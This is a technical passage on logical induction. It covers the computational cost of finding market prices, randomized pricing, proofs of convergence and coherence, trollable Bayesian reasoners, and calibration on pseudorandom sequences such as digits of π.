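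The looser schedule saves much less if the firm includes very steep traders, as the original firm does. In their proof that conditional prices form a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that copies another trader's purchases but must stop buying when a price ratio rises above 1. It cannot stop abruptly, so it reduces its purchases to zero as the ratio rises from 1 to 1 + ε_n. They set ε_n to 2^(-n), divided by the day's total order size if that exceeds one share. The copy then falls behind the original by at most 2^(-n) dollars on day n, or $1 in total. But on day 30, a trader copying a one-share order goes from buying the whole share to buying none of it as the ratio rises by about one billionth.

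The trader's weight in the firm is a fixed fraction, so it reduces the slope of the trader's orders by the same factor every day. The slope itself grows like 2^n, so even with a slack of 1/n², the formula requires about one more binary digit of precision each day.

### The cost of finding good prices

The market maker's brute-force search is extremely slow, even if it checks only plausible worlds, which is enough for the cap on gains. In the ten-sentence example, a regular grid fine enough for day 20 has about 10^87 points under the original schedule and about 10^53 under the 1/n² schedule, and the search must check up to 1,024 combinations of truth values at each point.

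For a single sentence, the market maker could work much faster. If the firm sells at $0 or buys at $1, it cannot gain at that price. Otherwise it buys at $0 and sells at $1, so its order must be zero at some price in between. The market maker can check the midpoint, keep the half in which the order changes from buying to selling, and repeat. If the example had one sentence instead of ten, 27 halvings would be enough.

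With many sentences there is no order in which to search, and complexity theory suggests that no fast method works in every case. The relevant class is PPAD, which contains the problems that a computer can quickly translate into finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in PPAD.

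Early proofs that approximate equilibria are hard to find covered only exponentially small errors. *Computing Nash Equilibria* extends them to errors that shrink only polynomially, using a fixed-point problem on a grid with many dimensions and eight points along each side. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that finding a fixed point to within a certain constant error is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, even for maps whose steepness stays below a constant.

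These results carry over to prices. Let f be a continuous map from the N-dimensional cube to itself, and suppose a trader buys f_i(v) − v_i shares of sentence i when the list of prices is v. If it buys s shares and the sentence is true, it gains 1 − v_i dollars per share, which is at least s, so its total gain is at least s² dollars. If it sells s shares, it gains at least s² dollars when the sentence is false. In the world most favorable to it, the trader gains at least the sum of these squares, so a slack of e dollars means that no order exceeds √e shares and that v is within √e of f(v) in every coordinate. A slack of one hundredth of a cent would give an approximate fixed point with an error of at most 0.01.

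A fast market maker that worked for every trader could therefore find approximate fixed points of every map that a trader's formulas can express. If these include the hard maps, the market maker's task remains hard in the worst case even with constant slack. But the trading firm is only one mixture of traders, and its orders might be easier to balance than the worst case.

*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) proves a related result about forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Weak calibration replaces sharp groups, such as "the 30% days", with points on a grid. Each forecast is split among several nearby points, in shares that add up to 1 and change continuously with the forecast. Each grid point has a total, which is the weighted sum of forecast minus outcome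 over all rounds. The weak calibration rate is the sum of the sizes of these totals, divided by the number of rounds.

Suppose there are d possible outcomes and the grid has spacing ε. Hazan and Kakade showed that if an algorithm could reduce the rate to ε^c, for some constant c > 0, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, every problem in PPAD would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

Their proof uses the forecaster to find a Nash equilibrium. In each round, it predicts how two players will move, and each player responds to the prediction of the other's move with a slightly blurred best response. The blurring makes the players' average behaviour a continuous function of the forecast. Typically, calibrated forecasts must be close to the behaviour they cause, so they are approximate fixed points of the players' response. Such a fixed point gives an approximate equilibrium.

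The proof has the same trade-off between steepness and precision as the market. If the players blur their responses over a distance δ, the slope of the responses is at most 2/δ², and the grid spacing adds an error of up to 4ε/δ². A larger δ reduces this error but makes the responses worse by up to 2dδ. Hazan and Kakade choose δ = ε^(1/3), which makes both errors shrink in proportion to ε^(1/3).

The result concerns total computing time across all rounds, so it does not show that any single forecast is hard to compute. It also does not apply directly to logical inductors, because the logical induction criterion sets no deadline for calibration.

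### Drawing prices at random

Defensive forecasting deals with almost the same problem as the market maker. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) credits the idea to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer and describes it as deriving predictions by correcting past mistakes. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026), the forecaster chooses probabilities that prevent continuous betting strategies from increasing their capital.

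Recent methods avoid searching for a fixed point by choosing the forecast at random. The strategies may gain from some of the possible forecasts, as long as their average gain over the random choice is small for every outcome. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) notes that such "expected" fixed points are easier to compute than true ones.

In the market, a simple procedure would be to start with every price at 50 cents and repeatedly add a small multiple of the shares that the firm would buy at the current prices, cutting the results off at 0 and 1. This resembles the map in the fixed-point proof, but the prices do not have to settle down. After K steps, the market maker posts one of the K price lists at random. With a suitable step size, the standard analysis of gradient methods shows that the firm's expected gain is at most

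N · M / (2√K)

in every world. For ten sentences, orders of at most one share and a slack of 1/400 of a dollar, 4 million steps are enough, compared with 10^53 grid points. The steepness L does not appear in the formula at all.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, use a faster method of this kind. Computing the forecast in round t takes time that is polynomial in the number of dimensions, d, and grows only with the logarithm of t. For a given class of tests, the total error after T rounds is at most proportional to √T, however the outcomes are chosen, so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. They contrast this with calibration that sums errors over a grid of forecasts, which requires a number of rounds that grows like d raised to a polynomial in 1/ε.

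A logical inductor must keep total gains bounded, so gains that grow like √T are too large. A market with random prices could instead keep the expected slack on day n below 2^(-n). The budgets work for any prices, so the firm's net worth still never falls below −$2 in a plausible world. A standard inequality for random processes then implies that, in any one world consistent with the theory, the probability that the firm's net worth ever reaches c dollars is at most 3/(c + 2), which is 1% for $298.

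This is weaker than the logical induction criterion, because it covers one world fixed in advance, while a trader can exploit a market through different plausible worlds on different days. A logical inductor is also defined as a computable sequence of prices. If the market drew its prices at random, no program could reproduce them, and the guarantees about the market's own prices would have to be restated.

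## Convergence and coherence in the limit

The most basic limit guarantees are convergence and limit coherence, both proved by Garrabrant and colleagues. The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ) (Theorem 4.1.1 in their paper). These limits come from a single probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory, so P_∞(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a world drawn from this distribution (Theorem 4.1.2).

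To prove coherence, they use a result of the logician Haim Gaifman from 1964. It says that limiting prices define such a distribution if they meet three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

- If the theory proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

The other laws of probability follow. Suppose φ implies ψ. Then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so their prices add up to at most 1. The prices of ψ and "not ψ" add up to exactly 1, so the price of φ is at most the price of ψ.

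Traders without memory can enforce Gaifman's conditions, which relate the prices of different sentences at one time, but not convergence, which relates the prices of one sentence at different times.

### The traders in the two proofs

If the price of φ never settles, there are a price p and a margin ε such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. The convergence trader holds H shares, starting from zero, and on each day orders

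(1 − H) · low − H · high

shares. The factor "low" rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from p − ε/2 to p − ε, and "high" rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from p + ε/2 to p + ε. For example, if the price keeps moving between 25 and 75 cents, the trader buys only below 37.5 cents and sells only above 62.5 cents. It earns at least 25 cents on each round trip and is never more than 37.5 cents in debt. Its profit is in cash, so it doesn't matter whether φ is true or whether anyone ever finds out.

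The proof of coherence uses four traders, one for each way of breaking Gaifman's conditions. If a theorem is too cheap, the first trader buys one share of it every day. If a refutable sentence is priced above zero, the second sells one share of it every day. If "φ or ψ" is too cheap compared with φ and ψ, the third buys one share of "φ or ψ" and sells one each of φ and ψ. If "φ or ψ" is too expensive, the fourth does the reverse.

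Suppose φ and ψ are mutually exclusive and cost 30 and 40 cents, while "φ or ψ" costs 60 cents. A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents in total, buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60, and keep 10. Once the proof that φ and ψ are mutually exclusive has appeared, the shares cancel out in every plausible world, because "φ or ψ" pays $1 exactly when the trader owes $1 on φ or on ψ. The settlement delay is then zero.

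| | Convergence trader | Coherence traders |
|---|---|---|
| Daily order | Depends on today's price and current holdings | The same number of shares every day |
| Memory | Reconstructs its holdings from all past prices | None |
| Work on day n | Writes 3n + 2 short equations | Takes about log n steps |
| Sentences traded | One | One or three |
| Proofs needed | None | A proof of the relation between the sentences |
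| Profit | Once per swing | Every day |

The coherence traders start on a fixed day, by which time the proof has appeared and the prices have almost settled. The late start is convenient but not necessary, because trading earlier would lose them a bounded amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe the coherence proof as a standard Dutch book argument translated into the language of traders. A Dutch book uses a single set of odds, so these traders don't need to remember earlier odds.

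The original paper also gives shorter proofs of both theorems by deriving them from timely guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the lemma about repeatable investments, but the direct proofs show that the theorems require much less.

### Coherence from today's prices alone

Convergence lets each of the four coherence traders fix in advance whether to buy or sell, because prices have almost settled when it trades. If prices kept moving, "φ or ψ" might be underpriced one day and overpriced the next, and a fixed order would lose on the second day what it gained on the first.

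A trader can avoid this problem by adjusting its order to the day's mispricing. Let

g_n = price of φ + price of ψ − price of "φ or ψ"

on day n. The trader buys g_n shares of "φ or ψ" and sells g_n shares each of φ and ψ, with a negative number reversing the trades. Once the theory's proof that φ and ψ exclude each other has appeared, the trader gains g_n² dollars a day in every plausible world. Its earlier losses are bounded. If it cannot exploit the market, the squares of the gaps must have a finite sum, so g_n tends to 0. The trader uses only today's prices and does not need to know the date.

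The same method works for every relation among a fixed, finite set of sentences. N sentences have at most 2^N combinations of truth values, and after finitely many days the proved sentences have ruled out every combination that the theory excludes. A list of prices is coherent if it is a weighted average of the remaining combinations. These averages form a solid with finitely many flat faces, and each face corresponds to an inequality such as "the price of φ is at most the price of ψ".

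For each inequality, a trader can place orders in proportion to how much today's prices violate it. If φ implies ψ but costs d dollars more, the trader sells d shares of φ and buys d shares of ψ, which earns at least d² dollars. Finitely many such traders force the prices towards the solid, but they don't force them to settle at any point within it.

### The alternating-block market

A market's prices can be coherent every day and never converge. Let φ be a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes, and suppose a market prices only φ and sentences built from φ with logical connectives. The price of φ is 1/3 on day 1, 2/3 for the next 10 days, 1/3 for the next 100 days, 2/3 for the next 1,000 days, and so on. "Not φ" always costs 1 minus the price of φ, "φ or not φ" always costs 1, and "φ and not φ" always costs 0.

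A trader without memory might buy one share of φ whenever the price is 1/3 and sell one whenever it is 2/3. It earns a third of a dollar on each matched purchase and sale, but each block is so long that most of its trades are still unmatched.

| End of day | Shares of φ held | Cash | Worst plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −9 | $6.33 | −$2.67, if φ is true |
| 111 | 91 | −$27.00 | −$27.00, if φ is false |
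| 1,111 | −909 | $639.67 | −$269.33, if φ is true |
| 11,111 | 9,091 | −$2,693.67 | −$2,693.67, if φ is false |

The trader's worst-case loss grows about tenfold with each block. Since φ is never proved or refuted, both truth values of φ remain plausible forever. The trader's possible losses are therefore unbounded, so it does not exploit the market.

No other fixed response to the price does better. Suppose a trader orders a shares at 1/3 and b shares at 2/3, where negative numbers are sales. At the end of a long cheap block, cheap days outnumber expensive ones by about ten to one. The trader's net worth per expensive day is then about (20a + b)/3 if φ is true and −(10a + 2b)/3 if φ is false. Its losses stay bounded only if neither value is negative. This requires −20a ≤ b ≤ −5a, which is possible only if a ≥ 0.

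At the end of a long expensive block, the proportions are reversed. The net worth per cheap day is (2a + 10b)/3 if φ is true, so b must be at least −a/5. But b is also at most −5a, so a is at most 0. Therefore a and b must both be 0, and only a trader that never trades φ has bounded losses.

The blocks have to lengthen quickly for this to work. If each block were only twice as long as the one before, the trader that buys one share at 1/3 and sells one at 2/3 would never be down more than 33 cents in any plausible world and would exploit the market.

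A trader that knows the date can also exploit the alternating-block market without remembering any prices. It buys one share at the start of each cheap block (days 1, 12, 1,112 and so on) and sells it at the start of the next expensive block (days 2, 112, 11,112 and so on). It never holds more than one share and earns a third of a dollar from each purchase and sale. The counterexample therefore applies only to traders whose orders are a fixed function of today's price, possibly after a fixed start day.

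A trader could even infer the date from another price. Suppose the market also prices a second undecided sentence, at 1/(2n) dollars above 50 cents on day n. A trader can double this excess to set its orders for φ at 1/n shares. It then trades about 2.3 shares in each long block, so its holdings stay bounded, and it earns about 77 cents from each pair of a cheap block and the expensive block after it.

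### Probabilities that depend on the order of proofs

In a more natural setting, where a reasoner updates on proofs by Bayes' rule, probabilities can also be coherent without converging. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a computable assignment of probabilities that respects the logical connectives and gives no theorem probability zero. For any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can push that probability as low or as high as they like.

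The proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, starts from the fact that no program that always halts can answer "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence had a probability of at most 1/2, we could use the probabilities to build such a program. So some theorem t has a probability of at most 1/2 given x.

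Since t is a theorem, so is "if x, then t". Learning this rules out the worlds where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x, but none of the worlds where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. Learning ten such theorems reduces even odds to at most 1 to 1,024. Learning theorems of the form "if not x, then t" can raise the odds again in the same way.

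A related theorem in the same post covers a reasoner that updates on the fact that t is provable rather than on t itself. A suitable sequence of theorems makes this reasoner's probabilities for some sentences swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

The convergence trader would exploit a market with such prices whatever the order of the proofs. So the convergence theorem holds for every deductive process, even one that reveals theorems in the most misleading order.

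A Bayesian reasoner can converge without traders if it has expectations about which proofs will come next. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a method by Sam Eisenstat that draws an endless sequence of sentences at random. Every sentence has a positive chance of being picked at each draw, but the method skips any sentence that contradicts earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Eisenstat treats the sequence as a prediction of the order in which proofs will appear. When a proof of φ arrives, the reasoner updates on "φ came next" rather than just on φ.

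An undecided sentence x could always come next, so the probability of x never falls below μ(x). Since "not x" could also come next, the probability of x never rises above 1 − μ(not x). The probabilities converge to limits that depend only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees proved, not on the order in which it sees them. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem proved, the limits are coherent.

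### What pricing slack does to each theorem

If the trading firm can gain a little from each day's trades, coherence suffers much less than convergence. The cap on gains keeps the net worth of trader k on budget b at or below 2^(k+b) · (E_n + 2) dollars. Consider again the trader that gains g_n² dollars a day, and suppose that the relation it trades on already has a proof when it starts. It then has no losses, so its budget never restricts it, and the cap implies

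average of g² over n days ≤ 2^(k+b) · (E_n + 2) / n.

If E_n grows more slowly than n, the right-hand side tends to 0. The average size of the gap is at most the square root of the average of g², so it also tends to 0. For example, with a slack of 1/n on day n, the tenth trader on a budget of $1 limits the average gap to about 18 cents over the first million days and 0.7 cents over the first billion. This bound still allows large gaps on rare days.

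With a constant slack of one millionth of a dollar, the same trader only limits the long-run average gap to about 4.5 cents. But the trade carries no risk, so a trader that multiplies its order by 2^n on day n, as in the earlier example of a proved theorem, still makes the gap tend to 0.

The convergence trader can't increase its orders like this, because it risks money while it waits for the price to rise. In the example with swings between 25 and 75 cents, it gains at least 25 cents per round trip. If it is tenth on the list and has a budget of $1, the original slack of 2^(-n) caps its gains at $6,144, so it can make at most 24,576 round trips.

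The trader can improve on this by reinvesting its profits. It starts with $1 and, when the price is low, orders a number of shares equal to its dollars times the factor "low". Since it buys only below 37.5 cents, it never spends all its money. Each full round trip increases its money by at least a quarter, so after m round trips its net worth is at least 1.25^m − 1 dollars. If this trader is tenth on the list, a cap of $6,144 allows at most 39 round trips.

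If the total slack is infinite, prices can swing forever. The market with extra buying and selling orders in the previous section has prices that do so with a slack of 1/n, even though the average gap in any fixed logical relation tends to 0.

A lasting gap in coherence costs the market money every day, but a swing costs it a limited amount however long the swing takes. A market with little slack per day can therefore still swing if the swings are far enough apart. With a slack of 1/n, for example, the tenth trader's cap allows at most 48 round trips by day 1 billion, and a 58th cannot happen before about day 10^87.

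### Pricing only some sentences

The trader used to prove convergence needs to trade on only one sentence, so a market that prices only part of the language can still guarantee that each of its prices converges. Coherence depends more on which sentences have prices.

Suppose the theory proves that exactly one of three sentences is true, and the market prices these three but no combinations of them. Pricing each at 50 cents doesn't violate any of Gaifman's conditions that apply to the priced sentences, because "φ or ψ" has no price for any pair. But a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.50 and owe only $1. Gaifman's conditions are therefore too weak to ensure coherence on a restricted set of sentences, and the traders have to enforce all the inequalities that define the set of coherent prices.

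Even then, the prices may not determine a single probability distribution. If two logically unrelated sentences φ and ψ both have a limiting price of 50 cents and "φ and ψ" has no price, the probability of "φ and ψ" could be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the probability of φ given ψ could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the rate of convergence is uncomputable

The uncomputability of convergence rates, mentioned earlier, is Proposition 5.5.1 of Garrabrant and colleagues. For the proof, suppose a computable function f(φ, ε) gave, for every theorem φ, a day after which its price always exceeds 1 − ε. A program could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

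- It looks for a proof of φ.
- It looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the program finds a proof, and the price search never succeeds, by the definition of f. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the price search eventually succeeds. The program would therefore correctly decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for a theory that can describe computations.

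This proof relies on non-dogmatism, which a market with weaker traders might lack. For a slightly stronger kind of prediction, the same conclusion follows without non-dogmatism from the result that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences. Suppose a computable function gave, for each sentence, a day after which its price stays above 2/3 if the sentence is a theorem and below 1/3 if it is refutable. A program could then compute the price on the following day and answer "yes" if it exceeds 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This program would separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no such function exists.

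The second argument applies to every computable market for such a theory, as long as the prices of theorems tend to 1 and those of refutable sentences tend to 0. Stronger traders or exact fixed points therefore cannot make the rate of convergence computable, though they may still speed up convergence for particular sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how the speed of convergence depends on the time a market spends computing its prices.

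## Statistical patterns and calibration

Every sentence about a particular digit of π is either provable or refutable, so its limiting price is 1 or 0. Statistical guarantees concern its price while the digit is still too hard to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual form, it gives the positions 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and for n = 4 a position with far too many digits to write out. If the traders can't detect any pattern in these digits, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1.

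The general result is Theorem 4.4.2, on learning pseudorandom frequencies. It applies to decidable sentences φ_1, φ_2, …, meaning that the theory proves or refutes each one, and a computer must be able to write them out in polynomial time. As before, a weighting assigns weights w_n between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum, and w_n may depend on all prices up to day n. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

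(weight of the true sentences up to n) / (weight of all sentences up to n)

tends to p. The theorem states that P_n(φ_n) then tends to p as well.

A weighting that uses only 0 and 1 selects a subsequence, such as every even-numbered sentence. The definition requires every selection to have the same long-run proportion p of true sentences. Theorems are the case p = 1, because every selection from them contains only true sentences. Independent coin tosses meet the definition with probability 1. The digits of π are assumed to meet it. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) knew of no answer to whether a program can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

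### Sequences without a steady frequency

Some unpredictable sequences have no long-run frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences grouped into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster states that the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even, so the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false.

Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But suppose the cluster of 1,000 sentences is true and the next one, of 10,000, is false. At least 90% of the sentences so far are true at the end of the true cluster, but at most 10% are by the end of the false one. Prices of 50 cents are therefore, on average, at least 40 cents too low at the first point and at least 40 cents too high at the second.

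Let B_n be the bias along a weighting, the weighted average of price minus truth value:

B_n = (sum of w_i · (P_i(φ_i) − truth value of φ_i)) / (sum of w_i), for i up to n.

Recurring unbiasedness (Theorem 4.3.6) doesn't require a steady frequency, so it also covers the clusters. It guarantees that 0 is a limit point of B_n, so B_n comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If B_n converges, its limit must be 0.

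To prove this, suppose B_n stayed below −2ε from some day on. A trader could then buy sentences in proportion to their weights until it had bought one share in total, and eventually make a profit of at least ε. A new trader could start doing this every day, but the lemma about repeatable investments rules this out. So B_n can't stay below any negative number, and by the same argument it can't stay above any positive one. Each new sentence changes B_n by at most 2 divided by the total weight so far, so the steps become tiny. B_n therefore has to pass close to 0 when it moves from one side of 0 to the other, but it can then move away again.

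Recurring calibration (Theorem 4.3.3) follows from a weighting that selects the sentences with prices between a and b. If their total weight is infinite, the proportion of true sentences among them has a limit point between a and b, and if it converges, its limit lies there too.

Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who knows which eight of ten sentences are true could price all ten at 80 cents and be perfectly calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) has a similar example, in which a weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Recurring unbiasedness is a stronger requirement, because a weighting can select the eight true sentences if traders can identify them.

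Conditional prices would look better than ordinary prices on the clusters, since the first sentence of a cluster determines the rest. But the sentences before φ_n have 2^(n-1) possible combinations of truth values, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that small errors in so many conditional prices would make them useless for calculating the price of φ_n.

### When feedback turns a limit point into a limit

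Unbiasedness from feedback (Theorem 4.3.8) states that B_n converges to 0 if the weighting leaves enough time between sentences. The weighting may be positive only on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a computer must be able to decide, in time proportional to f(i+1), whether the sentence for day f(i) is true.

The trader in the proof starts with $1. On day f(i), it buys ε · w shares of that day's sentence for every dollar it has, where w is the sentence's weight. It sells them on day f(i+1). By then a trader has had time to work out the answer, so by provability induction the price is close to the truth value. Each round multiplies the trader's wealth by about 1 + ε · w · (truth value − price). Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² for small x, after sentences with a total weight of W and a bias of B,

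ln(wealth) ≥ ε · W · (−B − 2ε) − C

for some constant C. If B fell below −3ε infinitely often, the trader's wealth at those times would be at least e^(ε²W − C), which has no upper limit. The trader never loses more than its first dollar, so it would exploit the market.

This trader can profit from a bias that comes and goes, because its wealth on any day depends on the average bias up to that day. It can't do the same with the clusters, because thousands of sentences are unresolved at once and it would have to bet on all of them before learning whether the first is true. If it risks at most one share at a time, it gains or loses at most 50 cents on a cluster of any length, but a long cluster counts for much more than that in the average bias.

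Theorem 4.4.5 avoids this problem by testing sequences only with patient weightings. A weighting is f-patient, for a function f, if the total weight it gives to days n to f(n) never exceeds some constant. A cluster that starts on day n ends by day 10n, so a patient weighting with f(n) = 10n can give each cluster only a limited weight, and long clusters no longer dominate the average. If the digits of π are unpredictable, half the weight goes to true sentences in the long run, and the theorem implies that P_n(φ_n) tends to 50 cents.

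The theorem also holds when the frequency varies, with the fixed p replaced by probabilities p_n that traders can calculate from the date and the prices. The difference between P_n(φ_n) and p_n then tends to 0.

### Why the trader's own orders must be among the weightings

To prove Theorem 4.4.2, suppose that the price of φ_n falls below p − ε infinitely often. A trader buys φ_n whenever it costs less than p − ε/2, but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Each order is between 0 and 1, and the sum of the orders is infinite, because if it were finite, the trader's old shares would eventually settle, and after that it would buy at least half a share whenever the price fell below p − ε.

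The trader's orders are therefore a weighting. Since the sequence is pseudorandom over all weightings, a fraction p of the shares it buys pay out in the long run, and it paid at most p − ε/2 for each. Even if its unsettled shares turn out to be worthless, its net worth is eventually at least

−1 + (ε/4) · (number of shares bought),

so it exploits the market. A trader that sells rules out prices that are too high in the same way.

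The proof would fail if pseudorandomness were defined using only weightings that ignore prices, because prices can contain information that traders don't have time to compute. For example, suppose the list of proved sentences on day n always contains φ_n or its negation. This is allowed because a deductive process can run for any length of time each day. Now change the market maker so that on day n it first sets the price of φ_n to its truth value, then finds prices for the other sentences as usual.

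Trading φ_n at that price gains nothing in any plausible world, and the firm can gain at most 2^(-n) from its other trades that day. Its total gains stay below $1 in every plausible world, so the market is still a logical inductor. But the market's prices for the digits of π are $0 and $1, not 10 cents. A trader that buys when the price is low gets only false sentences, for free, so it never profits. The weighting w_n = P_n(φ_n) selects exactly the true sentences, so the sequence isn't pseudorandom in this market, and Theorem 4.4.2 is still correct.

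Oesterheld and colleagues deal with the same issue in a theory of agents that choose between options. Their agent considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward, and tests them by following their recommendations on some days. In one example, an option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π on day t. Testing reveals the option's average value of 1/2 only if the agent's choice of test days is unrelated to the digits. Their theorem therefore requires the payoffs to be random even to selection rules that have as much computing time as the agent. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

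### What weaker traders change

Theorem 4.4.2 still holds for a weaker trader class if its traders can read prices, check which shares have settled and place the orders used in the proof. The weightings must then be ones these traders can produce, so more sequences count as pseudorandom. The prices also have to withstand fewer traders.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* contains an earlier definition that is also relative to a time limit. The 2015 paper tests a sequence with every program that stays within the limit. Among the first m sentences that a program of k bits selects, the proportion of provable ones may differ from p by at most

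c · k · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. A lower time limit again means fewer tests and more sequences that pass. Unlike this definition, Theorem 4.4.2 doesn't require the frequencies to converge at any particular rate, and it doesn't give a rate for the prices.

If a sequence is pseudorandom for strong traders, it is also pseudorandom for weaker ones in the same market, with the same frequency. A market with weaker traders therefore still prices unpredictable digits of π at 10 cents. It differs from a market with stronger traders only on sequences with a pattern that the stronger traders can detect and the weaker ones can't.

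Suppose a test takes 2^n steps on input n and outputs "yes" on half of all inputs. Let φ_n be the sentence "the test outputs yes on input n, and the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 0 or a 1". Then φ_n is true for 20% of the inputs where the test outputs yes and for none of the others, so it is true for 10% of inputs overall. Assume that polynomial-time traders can predict neither the test's output nor the digit, and that exponential-time traders can run the test but cannot predict the digit.

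The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% for polynomial-time traders, so the price tends to 10 cents for every sentence. Prices that exponential-time traders cannot exploit instead tend to 20 cents where the answer is yes and to 0 where it is no. The table compares the average squared difference between price and truth value.

| Test answer | True sentences | Error if every price is $0.10 | Error with prices of $0.20 and $0 |
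|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| No | 0% | 0.01 | 0 |
| All | 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The error falls only from 0.09 to 0.08, because most of it comes from the digit of π, which neither class can predict. But an outside trader that can run the test can still profit by buying the "yes" sentences for 10 cents when they are worth 20 on average, and selling the "no" sentences for 10 cents when they are worth nothing. Either way, it earns an average of 10 cents a share. If it never has more than one unsettled share, it exploits the market, but the polynomial-time criterion doesn't rule this out, because the trader is too slow to belong to the class.

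The prices improve by day 2^n. The test on input n takes 2^n steps, so a polynomial-time trader can run it on that day. Theorem 4.4.5 can then be applied to the sequence that has φ_n on day 2^n and "1+1=2" on every other day. Traders can calculate the right frequencies for this sequence, so the price of φ_n on day 2^n gets close to 20 cents or 0.

### Pricing slack and rare subsequences

Suppose a trader buys w_i shares of φ_i on each day i, and its losses never reach its budget. In any world consistent with the theory, its net worth on day n is exactly −B_n · W_n, where W_n is the total weight so far. If it is trader k on budget b, the cap on gains therefore implies

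−B_n ≤ 2^(k+b) · (E_n + 2) / W_n.

This limits how far the sentences can be underpriced on average. A trader that sells them gives a similar limit on overpricing. Since the cap doesn't depend on the weighting, the bound is weakest for weightings that count few sentences. The table shows the bound on day 1 billion for the tenth trader with a budget of $1. A dash means the bound exceeds $1, so it rules nothing out.

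| Days that count | Total weight | Slack of 2^(-n) | Slack of 1/n | Slack of one millionth of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 billion | 0.0006 cents | 0.005 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Every 1,000th day | 1 million | 0.6 cents | 4.8 cents | – |
| Square numbers | 31,622 | 19 cents | – | – |
| Powers of 2 | 30 | – | – | – |

If the total slack is finite, the bound tends to 0 in every row, though for the powers of 2 it doesn't fall below $1 until about day 2^6,144. With a slack of 1/n, the bound tends to 0 in every row except the last. With constant slack, only the first row gives a useful bound, and that bound never falls below about 0.2 cents.

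A trader can do much better by reinvesting its profits if each sentence settles before the next one that counts. It again buys ε · w shares for every dollar it has, but now holds them until they settle. Its losses can't reach $1, so a budget of $1 is enough, and the logarithm from the feedback proof gives

−B_n ≤ ε + ln(1 + cap) / (ε · W_n).

For the square-numbered days, with ε = 0.05 and the same place on the list, the figure is about 6 cents under all three slack schedules. These days stay protected even under constant slack, because only the logarithm of the cap matters. The powers of 2 lose their protection under constant slack, because their total weight and the logarithm of the cap both grow in proportion to ln n.

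Long settlement delays also weaken the bounds. If a share bought on day n settles on day 4n, a trader that waits for each share to settle before buying the next can make only 15 purchases in the first billion days. The bound then depends on these 15 shares, which provide no more evidence of bias than a sequence of only 15 sentences would.

### Classical calibration and finite lists of traders

In classical calibration theory, a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and sees the weather before making the next forecast, which corresponds to a settlement delay of one day. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) applies the standard calibration test only to forecasts that the forecaster makes infinitely often.

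A forecaster can pass this test without knowing anything about the weather. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) recounts Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's result that a charlatan can produce forecasts that are always calibrated. Later work extended the result to many other tests, and one response has been to limit the charlatan's computing power. A logical inductor's prices can be just as uninformative about the hidden test, since prices of 10 cents pass every check its traders can carry out.

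The classical theory also covers checks that count only some days. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) proves that, for any probability distribution over checking rules that don't depend on the current forecast, a deterministic forecaster can satisfy almost all of the rules. If there are finitely many rules and each has positive probability, the forecaster satisfies all of them.

Rules that depend on the current forecast are harder to satisfy, because it could rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, as with the earlier sentence χ. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts at random. Logical inductors avoid it because their weightings must be continuous. Weak calibration also uses continuous weightings, and it is computationally hard to achieve quickly in general.

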